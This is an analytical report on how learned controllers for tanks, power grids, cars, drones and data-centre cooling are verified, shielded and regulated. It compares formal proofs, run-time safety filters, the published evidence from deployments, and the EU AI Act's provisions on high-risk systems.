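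Knowledge of the plant also saves a lot of time. On a smaller version of the cruise task, ReachECO averaged 163 seconds without tracking losing states, 29 seconds when it learned them along the way, and 3 seconds with the exact braking rule. Process engineers often know such rules for their own equipment.

The benefit of repairing the steering controller is less clear. Some of the changed cells lie where the test runs almost never went, and Kresse and colleagues can't say whether the repair removed a rare failure or only satisfied an overcautious calculation. The tests don't resolve this because, by the 3/n rule, 1,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

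None of these tasks involves an industrial plant or more than four state variables, and each needed its own formulas for predicting the boxes. The models contain no random disturbance, whereas a factory's demand for compressed air changes constantly. A program could allow for changing demand by enlarging every box, but larger boxes make a proof harder to complete. An operator who already has an ordinary neural controller would also have to train a new one of a suitable type.

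### Building stability into the network

Engineers can avoid repairs by allowing only neural networks that are certain to be stable. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) did this for power grids. A grid's frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use, and falls when they supply less. Batteries and solar plants can respond through inverters, the electronics that connect them to the grid.

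Each controller measures the local frequency deviation ω and lowers its power output by u(ω). Cui and colleagues place two restrictions on u: it must be zero when ω is zero, and it must rise as ω rises. Their Lyapunov function is roughly the energy of the disturbance. Apart from a small correction term, and if the grid settles back at its normal frequency, this energy changes at the rate

−Σ (D · ω² + ω · u(ω)),

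where the sum runs over all locations and D is the natural damping of generators and loads. Under the two restrictions, u has the same sign as ω, so ω · u(ω) is never negative. The controllers can therefore only remove energy, whatever curve the training produces.

The network's form enforces the restrictions. For positive ω, for example, it might calculate

u = 2 · relu(ω) − 1.5 · relu(ω − 0.1).

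The slope is 2 up to a deviation of 0.1 and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 beyond that. Training can adjust these numbers, but it must keep every slope nonnegative.

For comparison, Cui and colleagues trained an unrestricted network on the same model of the New England grid. Its training loss also levelled off, but in simulation it caused very large swings. The training runs had lasted only two seconds each and covered a limited number of starting states, so an operator who judged the network by its training results would not have expected the swings. The restricted network stayed stable, and its combined penalty for frequency deviations and control effort was about 11% lower than that of the best linear rule.

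The proof doesn't depend on the grid's exact layout or parameters, a considerable advantage because grids change. But it assumes that lines lose no energy, that voltages stay constant and that generators follow a basic model. The restricted neural network also worked in a simulation with more detailed generators, which the proof doesn't cover. Stability means only that the frequency eventually settles, and it may first swing far enough to cause power cuts.

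Voltage control needs similar restrictions. Inverters can raise or lower the local voltage by changing their reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) requires each controller's output to have the same sign as the voltage deviation and to rise with it at a slope below a set maximum. The slope limit guards against overcorrection. If the tank's controller used u = −2.1x, an error of 0.1 would become −0.11, then 0.121, and keep growing in size.

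These voltage controllers see only their own location. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, let them share measurements over whatever communication links exist. Individual controllers no longer have to follow the rule, as long as the whole group does when their responses are added up. Each controller also moves only a fraction of the way to its new output at every step. That fraction must be below 1 and below

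2 / (1 + s²),

where s combines the steepness of the controllers with the grid's sensitivity to them. If s is 3, for instance, each step can cover at most a fifth of the distance.

Yuan and colleagues trained their controllers to imitate optimal solutions, not by reinforcement learning, and tested them on a simulated campus grid in San Diego. They prove stability from any starting point for a simplified, linear version of the power-flow equations. For the full equations, this implies stability only if the grid starts close enough to its resting point, and they leave how close to future work. Operators would want to know that first, because control is most urgent after a fault, when the grid is far from its resting point.

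### Training the controller and its proof together

Restrictions on a network's form suit systems whose physics is well understood. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) use training to search for the proof as well as the controller. They aim for contraction, which means that any two possible paths of the system move closer together at a guaranteed rate. If the tank's controller used u = −0.5x, the difference in level between two identical tanks with the same disturbances would halve at every step.

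In more complicated systems, the ordinary distance between two paths may grow before it shrinks, so Harapanahalli and colleagues train a second network that defines a better measure of distance. The training loss can reach zero only when linear bound propagation, the method behind the best verification tools, has proved contraction for a whole region of states.

They applied this to a model of a small four-rotor drone with 10 state variables. A known theorem reduces the number of extreme combinations of the bounds to check from 2¹⁰⁰ to 1,024. Training on a desktop computer took 644 seconds. The proof covers speeds of up to 5 metres a second in each direction and tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. At the guaranteed rate, the distance between two paths halves about every seven seconds.

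This system is larger than any that ReachECO certified, but the guarantee is weaker. It applies only while the drone stays in the region, and the proof doesn't show that it will stay there. In simulation, some drones left the region, although they came back. The proof also ignores the limits of the motors. Harapanahalli and colleagues name both gaps as future work, and both would matter for a controller that operates a valve, since a valve can only open so far.

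### When the plant differs from the model

If the disturbances in the tank reach 0.15 instead of 0.1, the closed-loop proof no longer applies, even though the network hasn't changed and its one-step property still holds. An error of 0.25 can now grow to 0.6 · 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.30. Starting from zero, the error can reach 0.15, 0.24, 0.294 and then 0.326, so the tank can overflow on the fourth step. The new invariant set runs from −0.375 to 0.375, which is too wide for this tank. A network that always removed between 55% and 100% of the error would keep the error within 0.273.

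The cruise-control proof has a bigger gap, because its model lets the car slow down at 100 metres per second squared. That is about ten times the acceleration of gravity and far beyond the brakes of an ordinary car. At a closing speed of 50 metres a second, the modelled car needs 12.5 metres to avoid a crash, while a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 156. The model also leaves out braking by the other car. These simplifications are reasonable in a benchmark meant for comparing repair methods, but the certificate doesn't show that the controller would be safe on a road.

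The specification is also incomplete, because the cruise proof only rules out collisions. A controller that fell further and further behind the car ahead would still pass. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes languages that can express requirements over time more precisely than a reward can. In signal temporal logic, for instance, an engineer who noticed the omission could require that whenever the gap exceeds 50 metres, it falls back below 50 within 30 seconds.

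### Can a proof guarantee safety in the physical world?

Dalrymple and colleagues argued for such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that model. They argue that this can give much stronger assurance than testing. Critics answer that the model and the specification are the weak points, because the verifier does not check either.

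Defenders can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact. The tank model only assumes a limit on the disturbance, and the proof holds for every disturbance within that limit. The assumption is also written down, so an engineer can compare it with years of flow records, whereas a neural network's assumptions are much harder to find.

The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can reliably bound the difference between the plant and its model. For a tank or a compressor, the physics is simple and the records are long, so a bound seems realistic for normal operation, though the records are weaker evidence about a burst pipe. The critics seem to have the better argument for a national grid, where the model would also have to cover storms, markets and human decisions.

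### What happened to Britain's plan to try it

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, set out to test the idea with a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits, and gives balancing electricity grids as an example. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* offered a single £18 million grant for the programme's machine-learning part.

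ARIA has since cancelled that part and moved the money to software tools for modelling and proof. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026: general AI models improved faster than expected, and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. Dalrymple has become the programme's technical adviser.

Cybersecurity is now the programme's first application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned funding round for physical systems but is letting existing projects finish, and may extend a few of them. Energy remains on Ammann's list of later possibilities, but the programme ends in late 2027.

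One of the programme's grid projects, *SAGEflex* at the University of Oxford, concerns teams of RL agents that would coordinate small devices at the edge of the grid. The project's founders say grid operators haven't adopted such agents because they lack safety guarantees. They plan a set of test problems and a software platform that could later work with a gatekeeper. The university says the aim is to give operators confidence in the technology, but neither its description nor the founders' includes a controller with a proof. So the programme hasn't yet shown whether the approach works on a grid, and its change of direction makes an early answer less likely.

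### Do AI-written proofs settle the argument?

AI has weakened the old objection that formal proofs take experts too long to write. Under Ammann's plan, AI does the difficult search for a proof or a Lyapunov function, and a small, trusted program checks the result. An operator doesn't have to trust the AI, because a wrong proof fails the check.

This protection does not cover work that no program checks. Kresse and colleagues used AI to help write their proofs and to derive the first versions of the formulas that enclose the system's path between decisions, and they reviewed this work themselves. A mistake in one of those formulas could invalidate every certificate that depends on it, so an operator should want a proof checker to confirm the formulas most of all.

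Making proofs easier doesn't make a model more accurate. Ammann accepts this, and writes that as proof becomes easier, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must then examine carefully. AI could also help with this by looking for hidden assumptions and unusual cases. But a proof checker can't detect an unrealistic model, so it would accept a valid proof about a car with physically impossible brakes.

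Ammann also wants programs that compare a running system with its model. In the tank, such a program could calculate the disturbance after every step as next x − x − u, and warn the operator whenever it exceeds 0.1. The warning would mean that the proof had stopped applying, not that the tank was about to overflow. The check needs a second, independent gauge. If the only gauge stuck at zero, the network would make no correction and the calculated disturbance would be zero, so the operator would get no warning even though the real level could reach the overflow mark in three steps.

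## Checking actions at run time in Google's cooling plants and a simulated power grid

A proof about a neural controller has to cover every command the controller could give. Operators can instead check each command just before it reaches the equipment and block it if it looks unsafe. The controller can then remain a black box, because the check doesn't depend on how the command was produced. Google relied on such checks when it let an AI system control cooling in its data centres.

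### From advice to direct control

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators reviewed and entered themselves. The operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the load over more machines, but found that entering the settings took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that a new version was controlling several data centres directly.

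Every five minutes, this version collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards combinations that break the operators' safety constraints or whose effects it can't predict confidently, then picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. It runs in the cloud and sends the chosen settings to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before applying them.

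If the plant violates a constraint anyway, it automatically and gradually moves to a neutral state. Operators can end AI control at any time, and the ordinary rule-based controller then takes over. The double check protects against errors in either list of constraints, but not against a hazard that both lists omit or a faulty sensor that both checks use.

Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling rose from 12% to about 30%. Google measured the improvement against the plants' performance before AI control, so changes in weather or equipment may account for part of it. Google kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

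Some of the settings surprised operators, as the agent's valve movements did at Yokkaichi. *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (Structured Cabling News, 2018) reports that during a tornado watch, the system at a data centre in the American Midwest chose settings that looked wrong to the staff but saved energy in those conditions. A constraint check only needs to test whether such a setting stays within the limits, not whether it is a good choice.

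Outsiders can't be sure that Google's system used RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count it as a confirmed case because Google may have used predictive control instead. The run-time checks would work the same way with either method.

### How the filter works

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar algorithm in much more detail. The researchers tested it on the chiller plants, which supply cold water for air conditioning, of a university and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. These are the trials that saved 9% and 13% of energy. The evidence for these savings is better than Google's because the researchers alternated daily between the AI and the ordinary controller for three months at each site and compared hours with similar weather and demand.

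Every five minutes, the system generates about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. All of them satisfy 59 constraints on the settings themselves, such as the lowest temperature a chiller may aim for. The system can guarantee that these constraints are met because it can check a setting before sending it.

Another 24 constraints limit what the sensors may read over the next 15 minutes. The readings depend on how the plant responds, so the system has to predict them. Ten neural networks make separate predictions, and for an upper limit, a combination of settings passes if

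average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C). If the networks predict 44.2 °F on average with a standard deviation of 0.5 °F, the sum of the two is 44.7 °F and the settings pass. If the standard deviation is 1.0 °F, the sum is 45.2 °F and the system discards the settings.

But all ten networks can agree on a wrong prediction. Luo and colleagues found that early versions often based their predictions only on the plant's current state, not on the proposed settings. The ordinary controller had rarely varied many of the settings, so the networks had little chance to learn their effects. Such networks might agree closely while making the same prediction for a safe setting and a dangerous one.

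The researchers found this fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. Average prediction error hadn't revealed it. They then used what they had learned about the networks to improve the safety check. They gave the networks fewer inputs and trained them only on data from periods of AI control, although they had about ten times as much data from the ordinary controller.

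The constraints were also hard to write. Building managers could easily recognise a violation, but they had never had to list every possible violation in mathematical form. Some constraints conflicted and left no permitted settings. Others blocked settings that the ordinary controller used routinely, so the team relaxed them.

When no settings passed, the ordinary controller took over. It also took over if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, and a person then had to flip a switch to restore AI control. In one trial, the AI kept within the sensor limits most of the time, about as reliably as the ordinary controller. This standard is reasonable for comfort in an office, but an operator couldn't accept it for a limit that protects people from injury.

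### Newer data-centre controllers

Meta has used RL to set the airflow in some of its data centres since 2021. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that a pilot cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4%. The company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres, according to its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), though most of its newest AI data centres use liquid cooling.

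Meta took a different precaution from Google. It trained its agent in a physics simulator because it considered learning on live equipment too risky. The training included conditions that the data centres hadn't yet experienced. Neither of Meta's two accounts describes a filter that checks each command, so the published case for safety depends heavily on the simulator.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2025) describes a controller trained on existing records and tested for 2,000 hours in a working data centre. The paper reports energy savings of 14 to 21% and no violations of safety or operating constraints. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 hours without a violation are still consistent with an average of one every 28 days.

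Other companies are applying learned control to liquid-cooled AI hardware. Jim Gao, who co-wrote Google's 2018 announcement, now runs the start-up Phaidra. GeekWire reported in March 2026 that Phaidra was working with the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Applied Digital to test and deploy a system that predicts heat spikes when computing work surges. A check every five minutes would be too slow if heat rises within seconds.

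Operators should be careful about applying these figures to their own sites. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another facility can achieve. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. It also describes a study that found far fewer temperature violations when an agent was trained on examples and its actions were corrected after it chose them than when penalties were added to its reward.

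### What a shield is

A shield is a rule that gives the set of actions the agent may choose from in each state. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) calculate this set from a specification of what must not happen and from a model that gives the probability of each possible next state.

They first define the risk of a state s over h steps. This is the probability that something forbidden happens within h steps even if the controller always takes the safest available action. The risk of taking action a in state s is then

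risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching each one. A state that already violates the specification has a risk of 1. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most ε, a threshold the designer chooses.

Rieder and colleagues sort states into four groups:

- In a safe state, the shield permits every action.
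- In a critical state, it permits some actions and blocks others.
- In a dangerous state, nothing forbidden has happened yet, but the risk of every action exceeds ε.
- In an unsafe state, the violation has already happened.

A shield needs a fallback for dangerous states. It can allow only the least risky action, or switch to a preset one such as braking.

Luo and colleagues' filter also removes actions before the agent chooses, but it relies on learned predictions instead of a model with known probabilities. It would be impossible to calculate a full shield for their chiller plant by listing every state, because even if each of the 50 sensor readings they used could take only ten values, there would be 10⁵⁰ states.

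### A shielded agent on a simulated grid

Another way to avoid listing every state is to simulate only the action the agent proposes. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, did this for topology control, the rerouting of power by switching connections. A neural policy, trained by RL on the 14-substation grid, proposes an action from a short list. A separate program calculates the load the action would put on every line one step later, and blocks the action if any load is too high.

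The paper's main text and appendix describe the setup differently. In the main text, the limit is typically a loading of 1.0, and the shield looks for the permitted action closest to the blocked one. In the appendix, the limit is 0.98, and the shield replaces a blocked action with no action. The agent in the appendix can only disconnect one line or do nothing, whereas in the main text it can also reconnect lines and change generators' output. An operator would need to know which version produced the results, because an agent that can't reconnect a line has fewer ways to recover from a mistake.

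Malik compared the two-level controller with a single-level ("flat") policy, with and without a shield. Each run lasted at most 200 steps. In the outage test, a line failed at the start. The policies had not been trained on the larger grid, which had 59 lines.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | Flat policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
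| | Flat policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | – |
| | Random safe actions | 102.1 | 0.96 | – |
| Line outage | Flat policy | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Flat policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Two-level policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Flat policy | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield without two-level policy | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Two-level policy without shield | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
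| | Two-level policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The shield more than tripled the flat policy's average survival after an outage. But the peak loading still averaged 1.14, well above the limit that the shield was supposed to enforce. Malik calls safety a "runtime invariant", meaning a condition that always holds while the system runs, but it did not always hold in these runs. One likely reason is that the outage sometimes left no action that would keep every line within its limit.

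The two-level controller survived every outage run, but the shield can explain little of this because it blocked only one action in every four runs. Malik doesn't report how the two-level policy performed without the shield in this test. By the 3/n rule, no failures in 20 runs is also consistent with a failure rate of up to 15%.

The results on the larger grid don't settle the question either. Malik writes that flat policies failed early under stress on both grids, but in the reported results for the larger one, the flat policy survived every run without a shield, with almost the same peak loading as the full system. On a further unseen grid, the full system survived 190 steps on average, but Malik gives no results for the other controllers.

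A comparison with doing nothing would have been useful, because Malik's flat policy may have been worse than no controller under normal conditions. If each step represents five minutes, as in the experiment by Dmitruka and Freivalds, 200 steps are less than 17 hours. In their test on a version of the same small grid, a controller that never acted kept the grid running for 5.5 days on average, though the conditions may have differed.

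### Why one step ahead isn't enough

An action can be safe at the next step and still lead into a losing set, like the one in the cruise-control model, where no action is safe. Suppose lines A and B, each with a limit of 60 megawatts, supply a town that uses 55. The agent proposes disconnecting line A. The shield predicts that demand will reach 58 megawatts at the next step, which would give line B a loading of 0.97. The shield permits the action because this is below the limit.

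Demand then rises to 66 megawatts, and line B's loading reaches 1.1. Reconnecting line A would solve the problem, but suppose the equipment has to wait three steps before reconnecting. Then no available action can prevent the overload.

If the chance of this rise in demand is 20%, disconnecting line A has a risk of 0 over one step but 0.2 over two. With ε = 0.05, a shield that looks two steps ahead would block the action, while a one-step shield would permit it. Leaving both lines connected has no risk over either period, since together they can carry 66 megawatts.

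Two steps may not be enough either, because demand could rise at the third. Rieder and colleagues therefore calculate risk with no limit on the number of steps, which is practical for their small models. If ε is also 0, every permitted action leads only to states that also have a permitted action. These states form an invariant set, so the agent always has a safe action as long as the model is right and the agent starts in one of these states.

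A threshold above 0 gives a weaker guarantee because it applies to each decision separately. Small risks can add up over many steps, as they could for the thermostat controller that An and colleagues checked. Malik acknowledges that the grid shield looks only one step ahead and suggests that future work try longer predictions, particularly for overloads that spread with a delay.

### What a real guarantee requires

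Even a shield with no limit on the number of steps is only as good as its model of the plant. Malik's shield could use the simulator itself to predict the result of an action, but a shield on a real grid would need a separate model that is fast and reliable. Plants also change. Luo and colleagues describe chillers that lose efficiency over months as dirt and minerals build up, then recover at once after cleaning. A shield that allows for such changes has to assume the worst likely condition, so it blocks more actions.

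The specification also has to include every hazard. In the grid example, a shield that checks only line loading would permit an action that pushes voltage too high. Experience with the chiller plants suggests that even experts who know a plant well can't write a complete and consistent list on the first attempt. Shields therefore don't replace interlocks like those that stayed active at Yokkaichi.

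Sensors are another weak point. Luo and colleagues describe a chiller whose internal sensor read 2 °F higher than the main sensor on the water supply. The limit of 45 °F applied to the main sensor, so the agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F. The researchers present this as a useful correction, which it was if the main sensor was accurate. But if the main sensor read 2 °F too low, the water was actually at 47 °F and still passed the check.

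Finally, the shield needs a fallback that works from every state the agent can reach. A chiller plant's ordinary controller is a good candidate because it has a long operating record, but mostly in states that its own actions produced. An agent that runs the plant closer to its limits could hand over control in a state the ordinary controller has rarely handled.

The fallback also needs time to work. Suppose a server room must stay below 30 °C and warms by 0.5 °C a minute when airflow is too low. If the shield checks the room every five minutes and the ordinary controller needs six minutes to restore the airflow, the room could warm for up to 11 minutes, or by 5.5 °C, before it starts to cool. The shield would therefore have to hand over to the ordinary controller once the room reached 24.5 °C, while still well below the limit.

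### When doing nothing is dangerous

Many safety systems treat inaction as the safe choice. This works for a robot arm that can stop where it is, but an overloaded power line keeps heating up if the controller does nothing. One version of the grid shield replaces every blocked action with no action, which could leave an overload in place.

Liquid-cooled data centres have a similar problem. NVIDIA (2026) explains that a coolant leak may require staff to stop computing work, isolate the affected machines, and control power circuits and cooling valves. A shield that froze all the settings would let the coolant keep leaking. The order of the steps also matters, because closing the valves while the chips are still running could overheat them.

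NVIDIA's software addresses this with several fallbacks instead of one. Operators configure the responses in advance, based on where a leak is and how many devices it affects. A false alarm could still shut down a row of working machines, and the preset responses may not fit an unusual fault, such as a leak during a power failure.

When every available action carries some risk, a shield can only pick the least risky one and can no longer guarantee safety. Operators should therefore want an immediate alarm whenever this happens.

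### Explaining the shield instead of the policy

An operator who gets such an alarm will want to know why the shield blocked the other actions. A shield can be as hard to read as a neural network, because it often consists of a table with thousands of entries. Rieder and colleagues replace the table with explanations at three levels:

1. A decision tree shows whether the present state is safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe, and which conditions make it so.
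2. A second tree shows which actions the shield permits in states of that kind.
3. If the operator asks about a blocked action, a diagram shows how it could lead to a violation even if the controller took the safest action at every later step.

In one example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second permits only braking because the distance is less than 5 metres. The diagram shows that keeping the same speed would take the vehicle to position 5, and that even braking from there would lead to a collision within two steps.

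These trees reproduce the shield's rules exactly, which is possible because the shield's table lists the permitted actions for every state in the model. The tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds distilled from their grid network only approximated the network.

But the explanation covers only which actions the agent is allowed to take. If the shield permits both braking and changing lanes, an operator can't use the trees to find out which one the neural policy will choose or why. The explanation may still be enough for safety, since the operator mainly needs to know that every permitted action is acceptable. It doesn't help with an agent that stays within the limits but wastes energy or pursues the wrong goal.

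Rieder and colleagues tested the method on simulations of a motorway, an aircraft taxiing along a runway, and a frozen lake with holes. They measured a tree's size by its number of nodes. The table gives three of the results, with averages for the second tree.

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | One tree for the whole shield | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
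| Motorway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree. On the three-lane motorway, a single tree is about 400 times smaller than the table, and splitting that tree into two levels leaves an operator about a fifth as much to read. Splitting the tree saves much less for taxiing.

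Small trees are also easier to build when someone supplies useful measurements, such as the distance to the nearest hole. A power grid may have no equally simple measure of danger.

Rieder and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people understand the explanations, and they list a user study as future work. Tree size is only a rough guide to how understandable a tree is, since even one with 57 nodes could be too much to read during an emergency. A good test would include some shields with a missing hazard or a wrong model and measure how often operators notice. The trees would reproduce faulty rules as exactly as correct ones, so an operator could find the mistake only by comparing the rules with what they know about the plant.

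## What governments tell infrastructure operators to require

Operators have so far chosen most of their own safeguards. Governments now offer advice, and the European Union (EU) has made part of it law.

The most detailed advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which operators are not required to follow. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

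### Advice from nine agencies

Lack of explainability is one of ten risks the agencies list for AI in operational technology. If engineers can't tell how a model reaches its decisions, they will struggle to diagnose errors and audit the system, which the agencies expect to slow recovery from faults and put physical safety at risk. The agencies therefore want explanations mainly for diagnosis, which is also the use the experiments on feature attribution support best.

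The agencies say operators should explore interpretable models and explanation tools "where possible", but call it "an open question whether these techniques would be adequate for OT environments". That seems a fair reading of the evidence. But the agencies don't define what an adequate explanation would have to achieve, so operators have no standard to apply. An operator could set its own, for example by asking the vendor to predict from the explanation how the controller will react to a stuck gauge, and then testing the prediction in a simulator.

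The advice on control is firmer. Operators should limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". Every process that uses AI needs to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should decide in advance how bad the AI's output must get before the plant switches over.

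The agencies say "limit" rather than "forbid", and they don't specify how much control is too much. Their advice could be read as either allowing or ruling out the agent at Yokkaichi, which moves its valves without anyone's approval. The agencies count RL as a kind of machine learning, but most of their examples involve predicting faults or spotting unusual readings. Their strongest warning is about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

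Some of the less prominent advice from CISA and its partners may be the most useful. They want contracts that require vendors to disclose any AI in their products, report signs that it can act inappropriately, and let the operator switch it off. They also want staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. These checks guard against a faulty gauge, which can make an explanation, a proof and a shield all fail at once.

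### Which controllers EU law covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Its list of these systems, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but it doesn't include chemical plants.

A controller's status therefore depends on the meaning of "safety component". Legislators found the original definition too vague and changed it in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is "to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety" of people or property. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as optimising performance. But a system still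 counts as a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety", whatever its purpose.

This exception could matter a great deal for learned controllers because companies usually install them to save energy, a purpose that would otherwise exclude them. Under the exception, their status depends on what happens when they fail, which depends in turn on the plant's other protection. An operator with good independent interlocks can argue that a failure would endanger nobody.

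The European Commission, the EU's executive, takes a narrower view of infrastructure in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it issued before the amendment became law. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The authorities must also have designated the infrastructure's operator as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

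However, Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but aren't necessary for it to function. This description fits a fire alarm but not a plant's main controller, which the plant needs in order to run.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, classifies AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. It excludes AI that forecasts electricity demand, because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes AI that forecasts grid imbalances, although it acknowledges that a wrong forecast could affect the grid's stability. None of the electricity examples is an agent that switches lines or changes generators' output.

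The table gives a probable reading for controllers like those in earlier sections, if a company used them in the EU.

| Controller | Sector listed? | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | Yes | High-risk, according to the Commission's example |
| Agent that switches grid connections by itself | Yes | Unclear: the traffic-light example suggests high-risk, recital 55 the opposite |
| Data-centre cooling | Yes | Not high-risk, unless its failure would endanger people |
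| Valves on a distillation column | No | High-risk only through the rules on products |

AI can also come under the Act through the rules on products. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives two conditions: the AI must be a safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. DATUREX's *Recital 50*, which reproduces another part of the preamble, lists pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres among these products. Chemical plants contain many of both. A separate law now covers machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to it by August 2028.

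### The duties and their dates

The 2026 amendment left the Act's main technical duties for high-risk systems unchanged. Most of them fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system:

- Article 13 requires a system transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe its accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output.
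- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override it, and stop it in a safe state.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for instance through backup plans.

Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and appoint competent people to oversee it.

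These duties are broad, and none sets a maximum failure rate. A clear display and an accurate manual might satisfy Article 13 even if nobody understood the neural network. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions that affect them, but that right does not cover critical infrastructure.

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sectors and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legislators blamed the postponement on delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

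Controllers already in use before the deadline are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble of the European Union's amendment, the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

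This rule suits a mass-produced device better than a learned controller. Engineers train each agent for its own plant, so two agents from the same product line may behave differently. The amendment doesn't settle whether they are the same model, or whether retraining is a significant change. If retraining doesn't count, an exempt controller could acquire completely new behaviour without a new assessment, but counting it would give operators a reason not to retrain a controller that no longer fits the plant.

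### How safety standards treat learned components

Functional safety standards are older and stricter than either text. IEC 61508, the source of the SIL failure rates discussed for the Yokkaichi agent, covers safety functions such as interlocks. The 2010 edition of its software part advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. It also recommends formal proof for verifying software at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4. Engineers must justify leaving out a highly recommended technique.

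The international standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed machine learning in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical copy in 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*. According to its introduction, it is hard to explain why a learned function behaves as it does and to guarantee its performance. Engineers can show that a model is compatible with safety requirements if they understand the science behind the process. This is much harder when they use AI because no scientific model exists.

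The introduction also warns about controllers that keep learning after installation, because their behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. An operator who relies on test results or proofs should therefore freeze the network and repeat the checks after every update.

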